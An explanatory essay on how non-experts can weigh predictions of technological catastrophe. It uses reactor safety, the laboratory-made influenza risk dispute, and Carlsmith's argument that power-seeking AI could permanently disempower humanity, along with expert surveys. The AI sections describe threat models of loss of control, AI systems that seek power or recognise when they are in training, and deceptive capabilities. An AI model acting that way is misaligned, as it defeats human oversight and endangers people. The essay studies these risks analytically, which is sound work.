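# Judging predictions of technological catastrophe: one's own reasoning and expert consensus

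## What the choice between argument and expert opinion involves

People have predicted that nuclear power, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI) would kill very large numbers of people. Scientists and engineers are the ones to determine whether such a prediction is true, but how anyone else should decide whether to believe it is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. A non-expert can look at the reasons for the prediction or at the opinions of people who know the field.

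Argument and expert opinion usually agree, so nobody has to choose between them. The choice is hard when a non-expert reads a detailed argument that some technology could kill millions of people, or everyone, and she can follow the steps and cannot find a mistake. She then looks up what the scientific academies, regulators and international panels think, and finds that they have said nothing, that they disagree, or that they consider the danger negligible. The institutions may have missed something, or the argument may contain an error that a trained person would spot in a minute, and she cannot tell which.

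AI is the obvious current example, and three recent expert reports on it give no yes-or-no answer about catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), part of a series that began with a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in 2023, considered "loss of control", a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it severe enough to deserve attention. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that do not work if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up, warned that the gap between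 AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

A *warning* is a claim that a technology may cause a catastrophe, and a *reassurance* is a claim that a feared catastrophe will not happen or is negligibly likely. A *first-order argument* consists of reasons that bear directly on whether the catastrophe will happen, such as how a pathogen spreads or how a valve fails. A Nobel laureate's worry is not a first-order reason, because it concerns who believes the warning. *Deference* means believing something because a person one judges more reliable believes it, rather than because of one's own assessment of the reasons. *Credence* is degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.02 in a warning thinks it has a one in fifty chance of being right.

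*Expert consensus* is agreement on a stated claim by a large majority of the relevant experts, reached at least partly through independent checking. A thousand scientists who all repeat one colleague's estimate therefore don't count as a consensus. A *hard-to-test risk* is one whose probability nobody can check by running trials or counting past cases, because the event is unprecedented, is very rare or would prevent further inquiry.

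### Why trial and frequency give no answer

Insurers can use past crashes to estimate how often cars crash, but there are no past cases of an engineered organism destroying the world's crops or an AI system permanently escaping human control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked 272 experts about AI risks, found sharper disagreement over risks such as misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend), where the lack of historical base rates makes subjective estimates especially hard to calibrate.

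Some events do have a frequency in principle, but it is too low to observe. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg proposed the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. In one of his examples, experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies then accepted for parts of the population, should raise the rate by half a per cent. Confirming so small an effect directly would take about eight billion mice at 95 per cent confidence, or 195 million at 60 per cent.

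His other example is a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers estimate its probability with an accident tree. They list the sequences of component failures that could lead to disaster, take each component's failure rate from tests, and combine the rates. The result might be 10⁻⁷ per reactor per year, or one accident in ten million reactor-years. Weinberg remarked that checking that figure by observation would require building a thousand reactors and running them for ten thousand years.

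Even a long record without accidents might not be enough to confirm the engineers' figure of 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no accident in *N* reactor-years is about e^(−*rN*). To exclude every rate above 10⁻⁷ at 95 per cent confidence, this chance must fall to 0.05 when *r* is 10⁻⁷, which takes about 3/*r*, or thirty million, reactor-years without an accident. A more realistic record, of five hundred reactors running for forty years without a catastrophe, would supply 20,000 reactor-years. This excludes only rates above roughly 1.5 in 10,000, which is 1,500 times the engineers' figure. Such a record is therefore compatible with the engineers' figure, but also with a true rate a thousand times higher.

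Weinberg also doubted such calculations because nobody can prove that the tree includes every way of failing. Suppose that each of three safety systems fails once in a thousand demands. If they fail independently, all three will fail together once in a billion demands. But if a single fire or maintenance error can disable all three, and does so once in 100,000 demands, the true figure is about ten thousand times higher, and tests of the separate components will never reveal it. This is where Weinberg drew the line between science and trans-science. Scientists can establish that if every safety rod in a boiling-water reactor fails as the turbine trips, the result is a catastrophe unless the designers have added further counter-measures. Whether all the rods can ever fail at once is a trans-scientific question. Everyone who had studied it agreed that the probability was extremely small, but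 some experts called the event incredible and others did not.

In both examples the obstacle is practical, since researchers could answer the question with enough mice or enough millennia. Some risks are harder to test. An engineer can build a jet engine, run it until something breaks, and fix the design. Weinberg noted that nobody can do this with a dam the size of Aswan. It is even less feasible with a technology whose failure during a test would itself be the catastrophe and would kill most of the people who might learn from it.

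A reply to Weinberg in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. Many warnings about new technology may raise questions of the second kind. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed the available tests of AI systems and found only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios, but attributed this to immature tests and explicitly denied that it showed the risk to be low. Better tests may come, but possibly too late to inform the decisions that depend on them.

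Weinberg thought expert opinion was worth less than usual on trans-scientific questions, which science cannot answer, because it does not rest on the kind of evidence that gives scientific opinion its weight. Soviet and American engineers knew the same physics, yet for years Soviet pressurised-water reactors had no containment shells. The Soviet engineers thought the accident that a shell is meant to contain was not credible, and doubted that a shell would hold if the accident were severe enough. By 1972 they had reconsidered, and their newer reactors had shells. Weinberg still did not think the public should ignore engineers, because their knowledge is relevant to such questions even though it cannot settle them. He asked engineers to state openly where their science stopped, and complained that neither side in the dispute of the time over low-level radiation was quite willing to do so.

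### Why nearly everyone defers anyway

Even when experts are on uncertain ground, people can work out very little without relying on them, as the philosopher John Hardwig showed in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He listed things he believed without possessing the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor, and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

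According to Hardwig, a layperson can have good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for a claim. Her reason is that the expert has the training and has carried out the inquiry. She need not know the expert's evidence, and might not understand it if she saw it, but Hardwig still considers it rational for her to believe the claim. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

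Scientists also rely on other experts, even within their own fields. Hardwig observes that an expert is an expert partly because he so often takes the role of a layman in his own field. Hardwig describes a particle-physics experiment whose published report listed 99 authors. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The teams examined two and a half million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the article was obtained. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that the result might require.

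Hardwig concludes that where there is good reason to believe that expert opinion exists, a rational layperson should not make up her own mind. She may raise objections, but the experts must judge whether they are any good, and she may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems sound to her. She can refuse to defer if she has grounds to think that the experts are lying, have a stake in the answer or are giving way to pressure from colleagues. Alex Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, a survey of the debate, reports that philosophers have since dropped Hardwig's claim that an expert's word gives a layperson no evidence that what the expert says is true. A reliable person's testimony is evidence, but philosophers still dispute whether it should replace one's other reasons or be added to them.

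Hardwig's argument is harder to apply to risks that are difficult to test, because of a condition he set himself. He says a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, as it does for the link between smoking and lung cancer. But if the claim is that a reactor will suffer a catastrophe once in ten million years, the chain ends with an engineer who has an accident tree and has not observed the frequency. Hardwig also expects experts to be nearer the truth than laypeople only where sustained inquiry is an effective way to find it, which may not be the case for trans-scientific questions.

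None of this means that a layperson should decide the question herself, since she is unlikely to settle with an evening's reading what experts could not settle in years of study. When experts disagree, Hardwig thinks she should suspend belief or, if she cannot, admit that she is choosing on some basis other than reason. He grants that she cannot rationally defer to experts if she has no way of finding out who they are.

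### Finding someone to defer to

That last concession is serious because the word "expert" has two senses. An expert in what Worsnip calls the status sense is anyone the public recognises as an authority on a subject, while an expert in the reliability sense has a good record of being right about it.

The advice to trust experts has a different problem depending on whether "expert" means someone with professional status or someone who is reliable. Status is easy to check because professorships and seats on panels are public, but people who hold these positions can be misinformed or lean towards whatever attracts research grants, and a few will lie. Reliability is what makes deference sensible, but outsiders can hardly see it. To learn whether someone has usually been right, they need a way to find out the truth without relying on her word, and if they have one, they need her much less. Worsnip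 tentatively suggests, as a compromise, treating people with the status of experts as experts unless there are strong positive reasons to think them unreliable.

In many fields, outsiders can judge experts by visible results. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, points out that a person who understands no aeronautical engineering can still see that planes rarely fall down. Particle physics offers no such visible test, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work, which gives outsiders a reason to trust particle physicists too. If a field has neither a visible test nor a link to a field that has one, only an expert can recognise another expert in it, and Nguyen calls it a "cognitive island". A newcomer to such a field who has mistaken views will tend to choose advisers who share them, and their advice will confirm the mistake, even if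 nobody is lazy or acting in bad faith.

A hard-to-test risk can come close to this condition even when the surrounding field does not. Working reactors are good evidence that engineers understand normal operation, but poor evidence for an estimate of the worst accident, because a plant with a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe each year will very likely look the same for decades as one with a one in ten million chance. Nobody has a track record of predicting such events. This also weakens Worsnip's compromise, since an outsider would find no known errors whether or not the experts were reliable. Standing in a related field does not make up for the missing record. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 63 per cent of the AI experts it surveyed were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek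 similar means, such as resources. That idea is central to many warnings about AI.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) distinguishes epistemic authorities from experts. An authority only has to know more about a subject than the person who consults her, whereas an expert has to meet an absolute threshold. For some hard-to-test risks, there may be many authorities but no experts. A layperson's own judgement is no better supported, because she also has no record of how often the arguments of this kind that convinced her turned out to be right.

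She therefore has to split the prediction into claims that different people are competent to judge, then find out which of these the experts agree on and whether their agreement deserves trust. Next she checks the argument itself, allows for her own errors of reasoning, and looks at how earlier warnings and reassurances turned out. Only then can she weigh the experts' view against her own, decide how likely she thinks the prediction is to come true, and choose what to do if the question is still open.

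## Breaking a prediction into claims that can be judged separately

The sentence "a laboratory could start a pandemic" is hard to assess because it doesn't specify a period, a kind of laboratory or a number of deaths. Two people can both accept it even if one puts the chance at one in a thousand per year and the other at one in a billion. The prediction can be judged once it specifies an outcome and a date, for example that a flu virus will escape from a particular laboratory within a year and spread around the world. It is easier still to judge when broken into the events that have to happen first. A worker has to catch the virus, and the infection then has to get past everything that might contain it.

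The probability of a chain of events A, B and C is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The second factor is a *conditional probability*, the chance of B in a world where A has already happened. This can be very different from the chance of B as things look today, and many mistakes in such calculations come from confusing the two.

A layperson can then label each link by what it would take to judge it. A link is *measurable* if people have counted or tested the thing itself, as they have with infections among laboratory staff. It is *open to expert judgement* if nobody has counted or tested it but trained people have models or similar cases to reason from. If they have neither, the link is *speculative*, and a specialist's number for it may be little better than an educated guess.

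### The dispute over laboratory-made influenza

In 2012 two groups of virologists reported that they had made avian influenza transmissible between ferrets, mammals that flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. One group, under Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, worked with H5N1, a strain that had killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections. In late 2014 the US government paused new funding for such experiments. The public health researchers Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) defended the pause with an illustrative calculation in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*.

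They started from US records of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Workers at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, had caught infections four times in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. For the chance that one such infection would spread globally, they took a range of 5 to 60 per cent from simple models. Past flu pandemics had infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population, which was then about seven billion, and they supposed that the new virus might kill between 1 and 60 per cent of the people it infected. The numbers multiply out as follows:

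- Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year: from 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 to 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012.
- Deaths in a pandemic: from 0.24 × 7 billion × 0.01 = 17 million to 0.38 × 7 billion × 0.6 = 1.6 billion.
- Expected deaths per laboratory-year: from about 1,700 to about 1.9 million.

Lipsitch and Inglesby rounded at each stage and arrived at 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths. An expected toll is an average over many imagined years, nearly all of which would have no deaths. Their article also gives 2 million as the lowest number of deaths in a pandemic. This must be a slip, since only a figure near 17 million leads to their total of 2,000, and a reader can find it with arithmetic, without knowing any virology.

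The infection rate and the share of people whom past pandemics infected can both be measured, although the infection rate rests on only four cases. Experts can judge the chance of spread. The death rate is speculative, because nobody has caught the engineered virus. These last two estimates account for most of the width of the final range, contributing a factor of 720 to a range whose top is about 1,100 times its bottom.

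Fouchier, whose own laboratory was at issue, replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, which kept the structure of the calculation but changed the numbers. None of the four recorded infections involved a virus, so he put the rate for viruses below one in 70,000 per person with access to a laboratory. He then reduced it for each precaution in Rotterdam and reached 10⁻⁷ per person per year, or 10⁻⁶ for a laboratory with ten people. He cut the chance of onward spread from 5–60 per cent to between 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the laboratory's rate by the upper figure gives 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per year, or one escape with onward spread every 33 billion years. He called this negligible, given that the planet is only five billion years old.

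The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million, which breaks down like this:

| Change that Fouchier made | Divides the risk by | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only viral infections (none, so "fewer than one") | 4 | US records |
| Counting people with access, for a staff of ten | 3.4 | US records |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | His assumption |
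| Vaccination of staff | 2.9 | Studies of flu vaccine in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Studies of the drug |
| Less virus shed by a vaccinated, treated worker | 100 | His assumption, with some supporting studies |
| Quarantine after exposure | 100 | His estimate: one contact instead of a hundred |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not humans | 2 | Ferret experiments and his judgement |

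Three round numbers in Fouchier's estimate, 10, 100 and 100, multiply to 100,000. Without them, and with his other figures unchanged, the upper estimate would be one escape with onward spread every 330,000 years instead of every 33 billion. An outsider can see that Fouchier wrote that no exact figure was available for the individual measures and that he was assuming at least a tenfold effect, even though she cannot test how well a sealed cabinet works.

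She can also check the treatment of the US records. They show no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, but the true rate could still be above one in 2,044. As with accident-free reactors, the 95 per cent upper limit is three divided by the years observed, or 0.15 per cent, not far below the original 0.2. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, made this point and added that many of the infected workers in those records would already have had vaccines and prompt treatment. Reducing the rate again for vaccines and drugs would count the same protection twice. They thought a vaccinated and treated worker would be five to eight times less infectious, not a hundred times, and only if someone noticed the infection in time.

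The most serious objection concerned accidents that bypass several precautions at once. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff moved dangerous material out of its containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or free of a dangerous virus. People exposed this way work elsewhere, without the cabinets, the matching vaccine or the quarantine plan. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory sends out live virus by mistake once in 10,000 years and that one such mistake in ten infects somebody. Even the lowest estimate of spread, 5 per cent, then gives 5 × 10⁻⁷ pandemics per year, about 17,000 times Fouchier's upper figure. His product may be right for the accidents he considered but far too low for the laboratory as a whole.

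Lipsitch and Inglesby were also estimating the risk from an average American laboratory, while Fouchier was estimating the risk from his own. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument and applied it to 30 laboratories over ten years, which gives a 0.03 per cent chance of at least one infection reaching the community. If such an infection has a 10 per cent chance of causing a pandemic, and a pandemic would kill 140 million people, the expected toll is 4,200 deaths. Replacing the 10 per cent with Fouchier's highest figure for onward spread lowers the toll to about one. A reader who accepts his infection rate therefore still has to judge the chance of spread. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, stood by his estimate and objected that Klotz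 had not justified the numbers scientifically.

One link is easier to assess because it also appears in the argument for doing the research. Fouchier suggested that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly among people, but a main purpose of the experiments was to learn which mutations make wild strains dangerous to people. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that a quarter of ferret-adapted strains were dangerous to humans. The risk would then fall to a quarter of the original estimate, but health officials using the mutations to identify threatening strains would be wrong at least three times in four. A person has to use the same estimate for this link when judging both the risk and the benefit.

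The exchange narrowed the dispute. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to publish its incident data by biosafety level and called for open reports of losses and releases at individual laboratories, because outsiders could not otherwise check claims about a facility's safety. Eight years later, the editorial *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* still described the controversy as unresolved.

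### A six-step argument about AI

The influenza calculation began with a count of infections, but the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had no such count when he estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) chose 2070 as his date because many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He concentrated on systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as research or strategy, make plans, and understand what power would do for them. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

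Two years later, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasting in tournaments, about his steps. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives their median answers. Each step below is conditional on the ones above it.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Kind of link |
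|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | Expert judgement |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | Expert judgement |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | Expert judgement, partly testable |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | Speculative |
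| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | Speculative |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | Largely a value judgement |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | |

Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood, and low and high values for the steps gave totals from 1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 per cent. The figures are now a historical record, since the first step's figure was a forecast of AI progress from the spring of 2021. Anyone who uses the chain today should replace that forecast with what we have learned since.

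The table still helps locate the disagreement. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps, giving them a combined probability of 42 per cent against his 21. They gave the last three a combined probability of 0.5 per cent, about a fiftieth of his 25 per cent. The largest single difference is over whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human control, so a layperson with only an hour for the subject should spend it on that question. Carlsmith considered the last step substantially a matter of philosophy or ethics, which made him less inclined to defer to forecasters about it. That seems right, since being good at predicting elections doesn't qualify someone to judge which futures would be bad. But the last step accounts for only a factor of 2.4 in the fiftyfold difference.

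Small changes in wording can affect a forecast as much as evidence does. The same superforecasters gave an 80 per cent chance to the systems in Carlsmith's first step but only 40 per cent to "artificial general intelligence" by the same year. The definitions differ, so the answers can be consistent, but Carlsmith wondered whether the difference justified so large a gap.

Splitting a step further can turn part of it into a claim that researchers can test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated Carlsmith's premises as a set of related claims, including that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can run experiments on that claim, but not on the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

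### How multiplication misleads

If a prediction requires six steps and each is given a probability of 80 per cent, multiplying them gives 26 per cent for the whole prediction. Ten such steps give 11 per cent. These results are correct if each 80 per cent is a sound estimate of that step's probability given that the earlier steps have happened. But people often say "80 per cent" when they mean "probably", and if the right figure for each of the six steps was 95 per cent, the result should have been 74 per cent. A sceptic can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing the path to it into enough steps and attaching a reasonable-sounding doubt to each.

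Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, named this error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 per cent chance, and concluded that Trump had about a 2 per cent chance overall. Once Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74 per cent. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, and Silver's estimates for the later stages did not allow for that. This gap is better evidence of the error than Trump's eventual win, because unlikely things happen, and Yudkowsky granted that a low initial estimate might not have been crazy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns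 that readers who know the research on overconfidence are especially prone to the error, because they hesitate to give any step a 90 per cent chance even when that may be right.

The same failure to update can make a set of safeguards look much stronger than it is. Suppose a regulator is equally likely to be careful or careless, and three signs of danger appear. A careful regulator has a 10 per cent chance of missing each sign, and a careless one has a 90 per cent chance. The overall chance of missing any one sign is 50 per cent, so someone who treats the misses as independent will put the chance of missing all three at 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. The true figure is half of 0.1³ plus half of 0.9³, which is 36.5 per cent. Missing the first sign is evidence of carelessness, so it raises the chance of missing the second to 82 per cent, and missing both raises the chance of missing the third to 89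 per cent.

A chain of claims also covers only one route to its outcome, so multiplying the probabilities of the claims can give too low an estimate. Carlsmith pointed out that his product was a lower bound, since people might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. A warning still holds if the risk is higher than estimated, but a reassurance may not. For example, an argument that a virus will stay in the laboratory can fail because it overlooks the chance that the virus leaves in a mislabelled tube.

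*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing more routes to disaster can inflate the estimate. Ten independent routes at 5 per cent each give a 40 per cent chance that at least one leads to disaster, and an author who wants a higher figure can always add another route. The wording of the question also affects the estimate. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli objected that Carlsmith had asked what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when he could have asked what must go right for humanity to reach safety. If safety needs six things to go right and each has an 80 per cent chance, the probability of failure is 74 per cent. The chain that gave 26 per cent had the same number of steps, with the same probability for each.

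None of this shows that people predict better without steps. Jeff Kaufman wrote *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) to defend his estimate of the chance that a frozen body could one day be revived, which Yudkowsky had used as an especially bad example. Kaufman replied that he had made every step conditional on the earlier ones, though he agreed that it is hard to fully imagine being in a world where several surprising things have already happened. He also noted that Yudkowsky had offered only two cases of the method failing. Businesses routinely estimate what share of people will get through each stage of a process, and Kaufman thought this worked much better than guessing the overall share. Carlsmith added that a forecast with few or no steps can hide how many things have to be true together. Someone who says "about 10 per cent" without listing any steps may have ignored the same dependencies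 and alternative routes, but nobody can inspect their reasoning to find the mistake.

The number of steps also explains less of the disagreement about AI than the fallacy's name suggests. Carlsmith restated his argument in three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent, although he had deliberately kept the numbers consistent with his earlier estimate. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gave the same three steps 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which gives 77 per cent. Their totals differ by a factor of about seventeen even though they used the same three steps, so the difference comes from their views about AI.

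A forecaster can check a step-by-step estimate by also estimating the outcome directly and looking for the reason if the two differ. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters to make this comparison. The product of their median estimates for the six steps was 0.2 per cent, but their median for the whole chain was 1 per cent. Some of them may have judged the later steps without fully assuming that the earlier ones were true. Part of the gap may also come from using medians, because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' own products. This can't explain a gap between one person's own estimates, so she has to change either a step or the total.

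## Finding out whether experts agree, and about what

A layperson who has split a prediction into claims can look up what experts think of each one. Many surveys have asked experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and their results seem to contradict one another. Groups of experts have put the chance at 2 per cent, 5 per cent and 25 per cent, while in a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers only 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry. Much of the conflict disappears once she knows who answered, when, and exactly what the question was.

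### How wording changes the answer

The most widely quoted figure comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. They answered in October 2023, so the figures are no longer current, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes an unusually thorough test of how much the wording mattered. Nearly all the respondents imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and estimated the chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent.

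Respondents also gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in one of three versions that AI Impacts assigned at random. The median was 5 per cent for the chance that advances in AI would ever cause this, 5 per cent for the chance that they would do so in the next 100 years, and 10 per cent for the chance that it would happen because people could not control AI. The last figure is inconsistent with the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause this outcome and can't be more likely than all of them together. This probably happened because people answer in round numbers. In the general version 47 per cent of respondents gave a figure of 10 per cent or more, and in the loss-of-control version 51 per cent did, which was just enough to move the median from 5 to 10. Medians like these are rough, so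 a difference between 5 and 10 per cent doesn't mean much.

Answers about dates were much more sensitive to how the question was framed. Respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to beat people at every task by 2047, and the same odds that machines could take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reject this kind of question. They think it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. In their own survey, run in the summer of 2024, they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They analysed 4,260 responses. Of the 3,718 people who wrote something, 3.4 per cent mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6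 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs.

This result is compatible with a median of 5 per cent for extinction. A researcher who gives extinction a one in twenty chance, and is nearly certain that AI will spread misinformation, may well write down misinformation. The figure of 3.4 per cent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). Adding these to existential risk gives up to 12 per cent, which is more than the share for malicious use, although merging the categories for harmful and careless use gives nearly 25. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that extinction was a small part of what researchers worry about, but also noted that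 a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

A question that invites agreement gives yet another impression of what experts think. In the survey that found most AI experts unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A newspaper could truthfully report that 78 per cent of experts are concerned about catastrophe or that 3 per cent are mainly worried about it.

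Some surveys measure opinions about what should be done rather than predictions of what will happen. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. One researcher might favour a slowdown because of a 1 per cent risk of extinction, or because of unemployment, while another who puts the risk at 20 per cent might oppose it, expecting less careful developers to take the lead. In 2023, only 35 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress, but some of the difference may come from the wording of the question rather than a shift in opinion, because AI Impacts asked which speed would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future.

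### What counts as a catastrophe

The word "catastrophe" covers outcomes of very different sizes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports how 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* is typical of the trade press coverage.

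An outcome counted as catastrophic in this study if it killed more than a million people, cost more than 100 billion dollars or did comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. A hundred billion dollars is about five times the losses from cybercrime that the FBI recorded in 2025, so an expert could give a high probability while thinking mainly of expensive cyberattacks. According to the study's notes, the thresholds may not be equally severe, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. According to the same notes, the 10 per cent line is a convenient reference level, and small changes in the definitions could move a risk across it. The 24 risks also overlap, so a reader cannot add them up. For example, an AI system that helps someone to make a biological weapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

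In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people, within a five-year period (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 per cent if it is rapid. For the same event by 2030, the figures were 0.08 and 1 per cent. The same experts gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did 100 billion dollars of damage.

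| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None, or 100 years | 5% (median); 10% when the question specified loss of control |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
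| 59 people working on existential risk, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2% (median) if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| The same experts | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |

No two rows share both an outcome and a deadline, so the table can't show that any of these groups disagree. The rows also use different statistics, and a few very high estimates can raise a mean without affecting a median. Between 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts' mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 to 9 per cent while the median stayed at 5.

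The institute's 2 and 10 per cent are conditional probabilities, so a reader who wants one overall figure must add her own estimate of how fast AI will progress. The panel has not supplied that estimate, although the institute first reported that it had. When it launched the panel in 2025, the institute said that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030. It corrected this after a reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, pointed out that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert who is sure that AI will land somewhere between the scenarios, and that 23 per cent of panellists will call the result rapid, gives the same answer as an expert who sees a 23 per cent chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid. Someone who reads only the summary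 of a survey will not catch this sort of error.

### Who answered, and who did not

A survey of experts usually gets answers from only a small fraction of them. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15 per cent responded. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article in Scientific American, collected complaints from people on the list. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to answer. He thought that many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outdo humans at everything. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, ignored the invitation. She suspected that junior people with less email were more likely to reply, and pointed out that the list omitted the main conferences on AI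 ethics. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders who were worried about extinction.

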